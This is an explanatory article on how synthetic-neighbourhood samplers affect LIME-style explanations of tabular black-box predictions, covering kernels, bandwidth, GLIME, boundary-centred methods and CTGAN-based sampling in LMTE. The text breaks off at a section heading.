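# Synthetic neighbourhoods for explaining black-box predictions on tabular data, and how the sampling method affects explanation quality

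## How a synthetic neighbourhood explains one prediction

A machine-learning model for tabular data takes one row of a table, such as a loan application or a patient's record, and returns a prediction. Many such models, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine the columns in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. Often the person who wants an explanation also cannot inspect the model, because a supplier owns it. A model that people can query for predictions but not inspect is called a *black box*.

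One common way to explain a black box's prediction for a single row, the *test point*, is to generate a set of artificial rows near it, called a *synthetic neighbourhood*. An analyst runs the black box on these rows and fits a second model to the predictions. This second model, the *surrogate*, is simple enough to read, and its coefficients serve as the explanation. The procedure that generates the artificial rows is the *sampler*. Two analysts with the same black box and the same test point can get different explanations because they used different samplers.

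The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Its explanations can reveal flaws that a model's accuracy doesn't show. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. But LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

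### One refused applicant

Suppose a 24-year-old with two years in the current job and an income of 22,000 asks a bank for a loan of 15,000. The bank's black box puts the probability of default at 0.81, and the bank refuses. The applicant wants to know why. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The analyst first generates perhaps 5,000 artificial applicants (*sampling*), then uses the black box to assign each one a probability of default (*labelling*). These applicants never borrowed money, so there are no true outcomes to compare the labels with. None are needed, because the aim is to describe the model rather than the world.

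The analyst then *weights* the rows, so that those resembling the test point count for more. The function that turns distance into weight is the *kernel*, and its *bandwidth* is the number that sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. Here are the test point and three artificial rows, with weights from the default kernel of the lime software:

| Row | Age | Years in job | Income | Loan | Black box's output | Weight |
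|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test point | 24 | 2 | 22,000 | 15,000 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| A | 26 | 1 | 41,000 | 17,000 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| B | 47 | 11 | 23,000 | 16,500 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| C | 21 | 27 | 58,000 | 6,000 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The fourth step is to *fit* the surrogate, usually a weighted linear regression, to the labelled rows. The last is to *read off* its coefficients. Suppose the regression starts from a constant of 0.15 and adds 0.28 for an income up to 24,000, 0.17 for a loan above 14,000, 0.09 for three years or less in the job and 0.02 for an age up to 29. The explanation for the applicant is then that low income counted most, loan size came second, and age hardly mattered. The terms add up to 0.71, but the black box's output was 0.81, so the surrogate is an approximation even at the point it is supposed to explain.

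### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the test point and $\xi(x)$ its explanation. The black box is $f$, so $f(x)$ is the number it returns for $x$; in classification this is the probability of one chosen class. $G$ is the family of allowed surrogates, such as all linear models, and $g$ is one member of it. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In the paper's own version the penalty is infinite for any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise, which amounts to a hard limit on the length of the explanation. The remaining term, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$:

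$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the synthetic neighbourhood, and $z$ is one of its rows in the form the black box accepts. $z'$ is the same row in the form the reader sees, a string of zeros and ones. In the loan example, $z$ holds an income of 23,000 and $z'$ holds a 1 for "income up to 24,000". $D$ is a distance, $\pi_x$ is the kernel and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. The loss is the sum over all rows of the squared difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the row's weight. Finding the best $K$ columns exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select columns with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the surrogate on the selected columns by least squares.

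The sampler has no symbol of its own in these formulas. It enters through $\mathcal{Z}$. If the sampler draws rows with density $q(z)$, then with many samples the loss, divided by their number, approaches

$$\int q(z)\,\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2\,dz$$

The surrogate therefore approximates the black box with each point $z$ weighted by $q(z)\,\pi_x(z)$, the sampler's density times the kernel weight, which we call the *effective neighbourhood*. Narrowing the kernel does not add rows where the sampler never draws them. If the sampler spreads rows across the whole table, only the kernel keeps the explanation local.

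### What the lime software draws by default

For text and images, the sampler described in the 2016 paper switches off words or image patches chosen uniformly at random. The authors' software added support for tables, and accounts of its default tabular sampler differ, partly because that sampler has two modes.

According to LIME's documentation, it draws values for numerical columns from a Normal(0,1) distribution and rescales them by each column's mean and standard deviation in the training data. This is presumably where the description "unit Gaussian" comes from. The source code in *lime tabular* does this only when the user turns off binning, which is on by default. With binning on, the code cuts each numerical column into four bins at its quartiles. For every artificial row, it picks a bin in each of these columns with probability equal to that bin's share of the training data, then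 draws a value from a Gaussian cut off at the bin's edges. In both modes, it draws values for categorical columns, such as type of housing, according to their frequency in the training data.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default as choosing a bin uniformly, then drawing a value from a truncated Gaussian. The code actually chooses bins by their frequency in the data, but the result is usually about the same because each quartile bin holds about a quarter of the data. The results differ when a column repeats one value many times. If 70% of applicants have no missed payments, the code puts about 70% of its artificial applicants in that bin too.

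The `sample_around_instance` option centres the Gaussian on the test point instead of the column's mean. It has no effect unless binning is off, and it never affects categorical columns. With the default settings, the code therefore samples from the same distribution for every applicant in the table. It uses the test point only afterwards, to mark which bins match and compute the weights, although the documentation describes "randomly perturbing features from the instance".

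The default bandwidth is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as the square root of 0.75 times that number, which is about 15% wider, but the code and the documentation both use the narrower figure. The code also takes the square root of the paper's kernel, which gives a weight of $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$ for bandwidth $w$. With binning on, $d^2$ is the number of columns in which the artificial row falls into a different bin from the test point. The default neighbourhood is then very broad, because a row that differs from the test point in every column still has a weight of about 0.41, however many columns the table has.

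After weighting the rows, the software fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a mild penalty on large coefficients. It uses 5,000 rows by default and reports up to ten columns.

Other packages sample differently. ELI5, a separate Python library, draws its rows by kernel density estimation, which spreads a little probability around each known row and samples from the combined distribution. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two more implementations, one that bins differently for each test point and one that does not bin at all. A paper that reports a comparison with LIME may therefore have used any of several samplers, so readers have to check which one.

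Both modes of the original software sample each column independently, which is how row C, a 21-year-old with 27 years in the same job, got into the table above. Suppose the youngest quarter of the bank's customers are 29 or under, and the quarter with the longest service have more than 16 years in their jobs. No real customer belongs to both groups. Independent sampling puts a row in both with probability one in sixteen, so a default run of 5,000 rows contains around 300 such people. Garreau and von Luxburg write that a strong correlation between two columns leaves "no trace" in the samples. Row C is an *off-distribution sample*, a row whose combination of values real data rarely or never contain. The black box still returned 0.12 for it, and the kernel gave it half the weight of the test point, because the kernel measures only distance, not whether such a person could exist.

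Independent draws have some advantages. For the default sampler without column selection, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a column the black box ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that a linear black box gets an explanation proportional to its true coefficients. But they found artefacts that can mislead when the black box is built from decision trees.

The roadmap in the LIME repository lists "better ways to sample around a data point for tabular data". The obvious candidate is a *tabular generative model*, which is trained on the rows of a table and can produce new rows with a similar joint distribution. For example, if age and years in a job rise together in the real rows, they also do so in the artificial ones.

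### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

Whether such a replacement is better depends on what the user wants from it. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs on a stated set of points. The set must be stated because a surrogate can fit the sampler's rows well but real applicants badly. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when something that should not matter changes slightly, such as the random seed, the test point, or the generator's training run. *ABLE* (2025), a paper on building surrogates from pairs of adversarial points, treats fidelity and stability as the critical properties of a useful local explanation. *Plausibility* is how closely the synthetic rows resemble real ones, so it describes the samples rather than the surrogate.

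An explanation can be stable without being faithful, as the default sampler shows. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with enough samples, the explanation's coefficients settle on fixed values that depend on the test point only through the bins it falls into. Two applicants with incomes of 12,000 and 23,900 who share every bin therefore get the same explanation, up to sampling noise. The explanation is very stable within these bins, but the black box may treat the two applicants quite differently, in which case at least one of their explanations is unfaithful. If the second applicant's income rises past the 24,000 boundary, the explanation can change completely.

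An explanation method can give consistent results across repeated runs and still approximate the model poorly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that ordinary LIME with a linear surrogate often had stability scores close to the maximum of 1.0 across repeated runs. Its fidelity on California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices, was only 0.297.

Making synthetic rows more plausible can improve an explanation in one way and weaken it in another. If the sampler stops producing people like row C, the surrogate doesn't have to fit the black box's behaviour in places where no applicant will ever be, which should improve fidelity on real rows. But if age and years in the job always rise together in the synthetic rows, the regression has little information to distinguish which of the two the black box relies on, so a new seed can shift the coefficient from one column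 to the other. Row C is absurd, but it helps to separate the two columns. Shrinking the neighbourhood also involves a trade-off. A straight line fits a smooth black box better over a small region, but a black box made of decision trees may return one constant value there, leaving no variation to explain.

A high-fidelity explanation may still give little insight into the prediction it explains. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compared three explainers on fidelity and on relevance, meaning whether a faithful explanation gives such insight. LIME's fidelity remained the highest on fresh samples, but the explainers' ranking by relevance differed from their ranking by fidelity.

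### Variants since 2016

Researchers dissatisfied with the original LIME have developed many successors. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 techniques for tables, text, images and other data, about 30 of which change how samples are generated. Some select from candidate rows, for instance by keeping those near the black box's decision boundary. Some take neighbours from clusters of the training data or search for rows with a genetic algorithm. Others first learn the data's distribution, using a mixture of Gaussians or an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses rows and reconstructs them), then sample from it.

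It is harder to say which LIME variants work. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the techniques. Many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME, and those that include others often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because code for these two exists. So there is plenty of evidence that some samplers beat standard LIME's independent draws from quartile bins, but far less on how those samplers compare with each other.

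Many LIME variants change several steps at once. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduced HF-LIME, which samples inside a ball around the test point and replaces the linear surrogate with a flexible curve. HF-LIME had significantly lower errors than standard LIME, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* attributes the improvement to both changes. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the sampler, because changing the surrogate alone can greatly improve fidelity. On California Housing, the neural decision tree in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* raised fidelity from 0.297 to 0.960.

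## Choosing where the neighbourhood lies and how wide it is

Because the effective neighbourhood is the sampler's density $q(z)$ times the kernel weight $\pi_x(z)$, the same bandwidth can produce a narrow neighbourhood with one sampler and a wide one with another. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, divide this product by its total, which turns it into an ordinary probability distribution:

$$\tilde q(z) = \frac{q(z)\,\pi_x(z)}{\int q(t)\,\pi_x(t)\,dt}$$

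With enough rows, drawing from $\tilde q$ and weighting every row equally gives the same surrogate as drawing from $q$ and then weighting the rows by the kernel, as long as the analyst rescales the regression's penalty to match.

### Multiplying the sampler by the kernel

The product has a simple form when both factors are Gaussian. Take one standardised column, and suppose the sampler draws from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Let the kernel be $\exp(-d^2/\nu^2)$, as in the 2016 LIME paper, where $\nu$ is the bandwidth and $d = z - x$ is the distance from the test point. Then

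$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-m)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-x)^2}{\nu^2}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-c)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

Matching the terms in $z^2$ and in $z$ on the two sides gives

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{2}{\nu^2}, \qquad c = \tau^2\left(\frac{m}{s^2} + \frac{2x}{\nu^2}\right)$$

So weighted samples with variance $s^2$ act like unweighted samples with variance $\tau^2$. With $s = \nu = 1$, $\tau^2 = 1/3$. The centre $c$ lies two thirds of the way from the sampler's mean to the test point, and coincides with the test point only if the sampler's mean does.

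The lime software uses the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, which replaces the term $2/\nu^2$ with $1/w^2$. Setting $s = w = 1$ then gives a variance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) uses the same kernel.

The formula shows that the software's default bandwidth, $w = 0.75\sqrt{d}$ for data with $d$ columns, does little to localise the explanation. In the table below, the second and third columns apply when the user turns binning off and the sampler draws around the data's column means. The last column applies to the default setting, with binning on, where the sampler puts a value in the test point's own bin 25% of the time. Weighting raises that share to $1/(1 + 3e^{-1/2w^2})$.

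| Columns in the table | Position of the centre, from the mean (0%) to the test point (100%) | Standard deviation $\tau$ | Share of weight in the test point's bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 0.83 | 29% |
| 10 | 15% | 0.92 | 27% |
| 20 | 8% | 0.96 | 26% |

With four columns and no binning, an applicant whose income is two standard deviations below average gets an explanation centred 0.6 standard deviations below average. With 20 columns, the neighbourhood is almost the same as the distribution the sampler drew from.

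A tabular generative model usually has no such closed formula, but the multiplication still applies. If the model produces many rows for a large group of customers and few for a small group at the same distance from the test point, the surrogate will mostly fit the large group.

### From wide bandwidths to narrow ones

For the default binned sampler, Garreau and von Luxburg worked out how the coefficients change with the bandwidth. When the bandwidth is very large, every row's weight approaches 1, so the kernel has almost no effect. With four equally filled bins per feature, each coefficient then approaches the black box's average output for rows in the test point's bin minus its average for rows outside it. For the refused loan applicant, the income coefficient would be the average predicted default probability of all artificial applicants earning up to 24,000, minus the average for everyone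 else. The applicant's age, job and loan size would not affect it.

At very small bandwidths the coefficients shrink towards zero. The ridge penalty seems to cause this, because Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, which omits the penalty, gives coefficients for a linear black box that don't depend on the bandwidth. As the bandwidth falls, rows that differ from the test point in even one bin lose their weight. With ten columns, only about one row in a million matches the test point in every bin, and those rows can't be used to estimate the effect of any single column. The sampled rows then have almost no influence on the fit, so the coefficients move towards zero, where the penalty is smallest.

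In between, a coefficient can change sign, so a user would conclude at some bandwidths that a column raised the prediction and at others that it lowered it. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a kernel regressor trained on the Wine dataset, running LIME 100 times with 1,000 samples at each bandwidth. Their formula for additive black boxes, which sum a separate function of each column, does not depend on the bandwidth, so the sign change must come from interactions between columns. For example, a low income might raise the predicted risk for people new to their jobs but lower it for everyone else. If the applicant is new to their job, a narrow kernel favours rows with the same short service and gives low income a positive coefficient, while a wide one averages over all lengths of service and may give it a negative coefficient.

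Kernels that measure the distance between the rows themselves, instead of counting mismatched bins, can also give a coefficient of zero, at some bandwidths, to a column that the black box uses. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg used the black box $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight more columns that it ignored. At a bandwidth of 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, but at 0.53 the second one vanished. This happens when the centre of the effective neighbourhood falls in the middle of the test point's bin, because a linear function then has the same average inside the bin as outside. The centre moves from the test point towards the sampler's mean as the bandwidth grows, and it can pass the middle of the bin. For example, in a standardised column with a bin from 0 to 0.67, a test point at 0.5 has a coefficient of zero at a bandwidth of about 0.69.

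Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths, which avoid both the vanishing coefficients and the erratic middle range, and they consider the software's default satisfactory. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* objects that the default is above 1 for any table with at least two columns and "cannot be regarded as truly local". A large bandwidth makes the estimate reliable, but the estimated quantity is close to the global difference described above.

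The neighbourhood's location and width matter most when a black box follows different rules in different places. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model that uses only columns 1 and 2 when column 6 is negative, and only columns 3 and 4 when it is positive. If column 6 is negative for the test point, columns 3 and 4 are locally irrelevant, but Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME struggles to identify the columns that matter. Any neighbourhood that includes both negative and positive values of column 6 mixes the two rules.

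Narrowing the kernel reduces the effective sample size because the sampler keeps drawing from the same wide distribution. Suppose it draws around the test point with a standard deviation of 1 in every column, and the analyst sets $w = 0.5$. The usual formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, then gives a fraction $0.6^d$ of the rows drawn, where $d$ is the number of columns. With ten columns, 5,000 rows are equivalent to about 30 equally weighted ones. With 20 columns, they are equivalent to less than one. *Green LIME* (2025) also notes that many sampled rows receive weights barely above zero.

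There is still no agreed way to choose the width. OptiLIME, one of the variants Knab and colleagues list, looks for the width that best balances stability and fidelity, and another variant adapts the kernel while fitting the surrogate. Other work fixes the width. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) set it to 0.1 and used 200 Gaussian samples per test point. Whether enough of these samples get a meaningful weight depends on how far they spread. If their standard deviation were 1, a sample one unit away from the test point in a single column would get a weight of $e^{-50}$ under the kernel in the lime software.

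### Putting locality into the sampler

A sampler that draws only from the neighbourhood avoids this waste. Tan and colleagues argued for such samplers using the example of LIME for images, which switches each patch of an image on or off with equal probability. With 20 patches and LIME's default bandwidth for images, 0.25, a typical sample has half its patches off and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a sample with one patch off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only two samples in 100,000 have one patch off or none.

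These weights scale the surrogate's errors but not the penalty on large coefficients, so when the weights are tiny, the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero. The small differences that remain between coefficients depend on which rows the random seed produced, so the ranking of the patches changes from run to run. Only a very large sample gives the errors enough total weight to counter the penalty.

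GLIME samples from $\tilde q$ directly and gives every row a weight of 1. GLIME-Binomial, the version for on-off samples, keeps each patch on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\nu^2})$. Tan and colleagues proved that LIME gets close to its limiting explanation if the number of samples grows in proportion to $d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of patches, and that $d^5e^{4/\nu^2}$ suffices for GLIME-Binomial. They conclude that GLIME converges exponentially faster. Both results give a number of samples that is enough, but they don't prove that LIME needs the larger number, so much of the evidence for GLIME's advantage comes from the experiments.

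The main experiments used two image classifiers and photographs from ImageNet, one from each of 100 classes. Tan and colleagues measured stability by comparing the top 20 patches across ten random seeds with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400 samples, as was GLIME-Gauss, which adds Gaussian noise to the original image. Switching off LIME's kernel weights also made it more stable at small bandwidths, while removing only the penalty helped a little. The penalty is therefore only part of the problem, because without it the regression still has too few usable rows to separate the patches.

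The result for GLIME-Binomial at a bandwidth of 0.25 may be less impressive than it looks. Its formula implies that it switches any given patch off about once in nine million draws. If the sampler follows that formula exactly, 400 samples would almost certainly be 400 copies of the original image, and explanations from different seeds would agree because they contained no information. Sampling from $\tilde q$ avoids wasting rows, but the analyst still has to choose a neighbourhood wide enough for the black box's output to vary. GLIME-Gauss doesn't have this particular problem because its noise changes every sample.

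GLIME also had higher fidelity than LIME on these images. Tan and colleagues measured fidelity by $R^2$, which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs perfectly and 0 when it does no better than predicting their average. With 2,048 samples, LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5.

An appendix adds experiments on text, and Tan and colleagues expect the approach to work on tables too, but did not test it. The benefit on tables is probably smaller at default settings, because LIME's default tabular kernel never gives a row a weight below about 0.41, so the penalty is unlikely to dominate. In *ABLE*'s tests on six tables, GLIME's average fidelity was no higher than LIME's.

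LEMON, a sampler for numerical columns, also draws directly from the neighbourhood. It picks a random direction from the test point, then a random distance up to a maximum radius. In $d$ dimensions, the probability density of distance $r$ is proportional to $K(r)\,r^{d-1}$, where $K$ is the kernel and $r^{d-1}$ accounts for the greater volume of larger shells. If the kernel is constant inside the ball, the distance is the maximum radius multiplied by $U^{1/d}$, where $U$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The neighbourhood is centred on the test point, regardless of the column means.

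*Beyond Linear Surrogates* compared LEMON with LIME at six bandwidths, including LIME's default, and found that LEMON's root-mean-square error was 47% lower on average. HF-LIME, which also samples in a ball but fits a curve, reduced the error by 64.8%. Since LEMON keeps the linear surrogate, its result better shows the effect of local sampling alone, and it suggests that much of HF-LIME's gain comes from sampling.

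In many dimensions, however, a ball has most of its volume near its surface. With 20 columns, half of the rows drawn uniformly from a ball lie in the outermost 3.4% of its radius. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ columns also places most rows far out, at a distance of about $s\sqrt d$ from the test point. An analyst who wants rows about one unit away in a 20-column table therefore needs a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 per column. Tan and colleagues similarly found that, on images, fidelity tended to peak at radii larger than the standard deviation of the noise.

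### Centring on the decision boundary

A neighbourhood around the test point may contain only rows that the black box puts in the same class. Such rows can show how the predicted probability varies, but little about what would change the decision. Laugel, Renard and colleagues therefore centre the neighbourhood on the nearest part of the decision boundary, where the black box switches from one class to the other (*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, 2018).

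Local Surrogate first runs a search called Growing Spheres, which generates rows in larger and larger spheres around the test point until the black box assigns one of them a different class from the test point's. It then draws new rows uniformly from a ball centred on that row and fits the surrogate to the black box's predictions for them.

To test it, Laugel and colleagues drew new rows uniformly from a small ball around the original test point and checked how well the surrogate separated the black box's two classes there. They used the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random row from one class above a random row from the other. The radius of the test ball was 5% of the distance from the test point to the furthest row in the dataset. These are the averages for random forests on four real datasets, with a version of LIME whose kernel width they tuned for each dataset:

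| Dataset | LIME | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width helped little on these tables, but on an artificial dataset with only two columns it raised LIME's score from 0.89 to 0.96, just below Local Surrogate's 0.97. This is consistent with the effect of dimension on effective sample size, since a narrow kernel leaves plenty of usable rows in two dimensions and hardly any in 30. Part of Local Surrogate's advantage may therefore come from having more rows in a small region, rather than from centring that region on the boundary. A ball sampler centred on the test point would have separated the two effects, but the comparison did not include one.

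*ABLE* gets closer to the boundary by placing points on both sides of it. The method has three steps:

1. It creates neighbours of the test point by adding Gaussian noise $z$, rescaled to length at most $r$: $\delta = z \cdot \min(1,\, r/\lVert z\rVert)$.
2. From each neighbour, it runs an adversarial attack, an algorithm that looks for a small change that flips the black box's class. A second attack starts from the resulting point and flips the class back. The two attacks produce a pair of points close to the boundary, one on each side.
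3. It fits a logistic regression to all the pairs, using the black box's classes as labels.

ABLE can use any of four attacks, but three of them need the model's gradients, which are unavailable when the model can only be queried. The fourth, HopSkipJump, estimates the boundary from queries alone and then approaches it by binary search.

The radius $r$ had little effect on ABLE's average $R^2$, which with 150 neighbours was 0.908 at a radius of 0.2 and 0.890 at 1.0. This makes sense, because the radius sets only where the attacks start, and the attacks then move every point to the boundary. The rescaling also puts nearly all the neighbours at exactly distance $r$, since a Gaussian vector in six or more columns is almost always longer than 0.2. The number of neighbours had a larger effect. At a radius of 0.2, going from 50 to 150 neighbours raised $R^2$ from 0.840 to 0.908.

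Even the small difference in results between the two radii is hard to interpret. ABLE's test rows come from the same radius as its starting points, so a larger radius also makes the test harder. The radius experiment also reports an average of 0.908 over all four attacks, but the paper's main results at the same settings average 0.879, and that gap is larger than the effect of the radius.

### What an explanation of the boundary leaves out

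Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, argue that people care about the decision boundary. Someone who is refused a mortgage may not mind whether a better credit score would have cut the estimated risk from 0.62 to 0.61, but will want to know what would have changed the decision. They add that classifiers' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so explaining small changes in them may not be worthwhile.

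However, explaining the nearest boundary can reverse the direction of a feature's reported influence. Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared LIME with their own boundary method, DBA-TAB, on a classifier trained with records of 303 heart patients. For one patient, DBA-TAB gave the number of major vessels a large positive influence on predicted heart disease, while LIME gave it a large negative one. The researchers point out that both explanations can be correct, because DBA-TAB describes the nearest boundary and LIME describes the probabilities around the patient.

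Such sharp disagreement was not typical. On average, moving from a patient in the direction of DBA-TAB's coefficients reached the boundary after 1.18 units, compared with 1.30 for LIME's. This measure favours DBA-TAB, which chooses the size of its sampling region to minimise this distance.

For the loan applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.81, an explanation of the boundary describes how the model treats people near the approval threshold. If the bank approves applicants below 0.5, this may help the applicant get a loan, but it doesn't explain why the model returned 0.81 instead of 0.6. The explanation may omit a column that strongly affects the probability around 0.8 but hardly affects it around 0.5. Another applicant with a probability of 0.95 could have the same nearest boundary point and get nearly the same explanation. Losing this information is a serious problem if the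 bank uses the probability to set the interest rate, or if a hospital uses a predicted risk to decide which patients to see first. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, has no decision boundary to explain unless someone chooses a threshold.

The nearest boundary point may also be a row that could never occur. Growing Spheres searches in every direction, including towards combinations like the 21-year-old with 27 years in the same job. DBA-TAB reduces this risk by searching only along straight lines from the test point to real rows of the other class. However, it needs access to the training data, and a point between two real customers can still be implausible. Categorical columns make the problem worse. In its experiments, *ABLE* converts categories to numbers before the attacks change them, so a boundary point can lie between two categories. In the Mushroom dataset, where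 all 22 columns are categorical, it may describe a mushroom halfway between two colours or two smells.

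## Training a generator on the rows nearest the test point

A sampler that learns from real rows should produce fewer impossible ones. If it learns only from rows near the test point, its output should also stay near that point. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) combines these ideas in a method called LMTE. For each test point, LMTE finds the most similar rows in the black box's training data and trains a tabular generative model, CTGAN, on those rows alone. CTGAN then generates the synthetic neighbourhood.

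### How CTGAN works

*Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTGAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into a row. The *critic*, also called the discriminator, turns a row into a score. Each training step adjusts the critic so that real rows score higher than generated ones, then adjusts the generator so that its rows score higher. Only the generator is needed after training. CTGAN is still in use, and DataCebo, which maintains the software, released version 0.13.0 in October 2026.

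Numerical columns with several peaks are hard for an ordinary network of this kind. Suppose a bank's customers include part-time workers earning around 12,000 and full-time workers earning around 40,000, with few people in between. CTGAN first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the column, and the fitting procedure estimates how many peaks there are. It then replaces each value $c$ with two things: a marker for the peak it belongs to, and its position within that peak,

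$$\alpha = \frac{c-\eta}{4\varphi}$$

where $\eta$ is the peak's mean and $\varphi$ its standard deviation. If the full-time peak has a standard deviation of 6,000, an income of 36,000 becomes "second peak, −0.17". For a value that could belong to either peak, CTGAN picks one at random according to their probabilities. The generator produces the same two items for each numerical column, and the software converts them back to an ordinary number.

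For categorical columns, CTGAN adds a *conditional vector* to the generator's random input. The vector has one position for every category of every categorical column, and exactly one position holds a 1. If housing can be "rents", "owns" or "with family" and the job can be "permanent" or "temporary", the vector 0,1,0,0,0 specifies "owns". Training penalizes the generator when the row it produces has a different category from the one specified.

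The conditions come from a procedure that Xu and colleagues call training-by-sampling:

1. Pick one categorical column, each with equal probability.
2. Pick one of its categories, with probability proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows that have it.
3. Pick a real row with that category, and show it to the critic alongside a row generated under the same condition.

The logarithm makes the generator train on rare categories more often. If 9,900 customers out of 10,000 have a permanent job and 100 have a temporary one, temporary jobs make up 1% of the data but 33% of the conditions drawn for that column.

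The two networks minimise these losses:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}[C(\hat r)] - \mathbb{E}[C(r)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla C(\tilde r)\rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

$$L_{\text{generator}} = -\mathbb{E}[C(\hat r)] + H$$

$C$ is the critic's score, $r$ is a real row and $\hat r$ is a generated one, each with its condition attached. $H$ is the penalty for producing the wrong category. The critic lowers the first two terms of its loss by widening the gap between the average scores of real and generated rows. On these terms alone, it could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. The third term, the *gradient penalty*, prevents this by keeping the slope of the score close to 1 at points $\tilde r$, chosen at random on the lines between real and generated rows. The weight $\lambda$ is usually 10. With the slope constrained, the gap approximates the Wasserstein distance,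 which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

CTGAN's critic also scores rows in packs of ten rather than one at a time. Packing helps prevent *mode collapse*, which *Generative Synthesis of Insurance Datasets* (2019) describes as a generator repeatedly producing similar rows. The critic can detect repetition within a pack even if each row is realistic. However, the Clover library, documented in CRCHUM-CITADEL's *Conditional Tabular GAN (CTGAN)*, turns packing off by default because Xu and colleagues' own tests suggested that it adds little once the gradient penalty is in place.

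### From 20 real rows to 500 synthetic ones

LMTE builds each neighbourhood as follows:

1. Find the $K$ training rows nearest the test point. In their main tests, Lahiri and Edakunni set $K$ to 20.
2. Rescale numerical columns whose values are not all positive, using their minimum and maximum.
3. One-hot encode the categorical columns, which means replacing each with a set of 0/1 columns, one per category.
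4. Apply a Box-Cox transformation to the numerical columns. It replaces $y$ with $(y^p-1)/p$, or with $\ln y$ when $p=0$. The software chooses the power $p$ that brings the values closest to a Gaussian, which shortens long tails.
5. Train CTGAN on the transformed rows, specifying which columns are discrete.
6. Draw 500 synthetic rows from the generator.
7. Reverse the transformations, so that the rows have the format the black box accepts.
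8. Query the black box for a label for each row.

LMTE then fits its surrogate, a decision tree with a linear model at each leaf, to the labelled rows. It uses no kernel, so the effective neighbourhood is the distribution the generator has learned.

Steps 2 to 4 are optional. Box-Cox works only on values above zero, but the usual rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 turns the smallest value into zero, so the rescaled range has to start above zero. One-hot encoding can also clash with CTGAN, which does its own. If the analyst passes "rents" and "owns" to CTGAN as two separate discrete columns, nothing forces exactly one of them to be 1, and the generator can produce applicants who do both or neither. Step 7 may hide this error by settling on one category, so the analyst can check for it in the rows before step 7.

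The "conditional" in CTGAN's name refers to specifying one category in one column, so a condition can't be used to restrict samples to people with incomes near 22,000. All of LMTE's locality therefore comes from step 1.

### The two-dimensional demonstration

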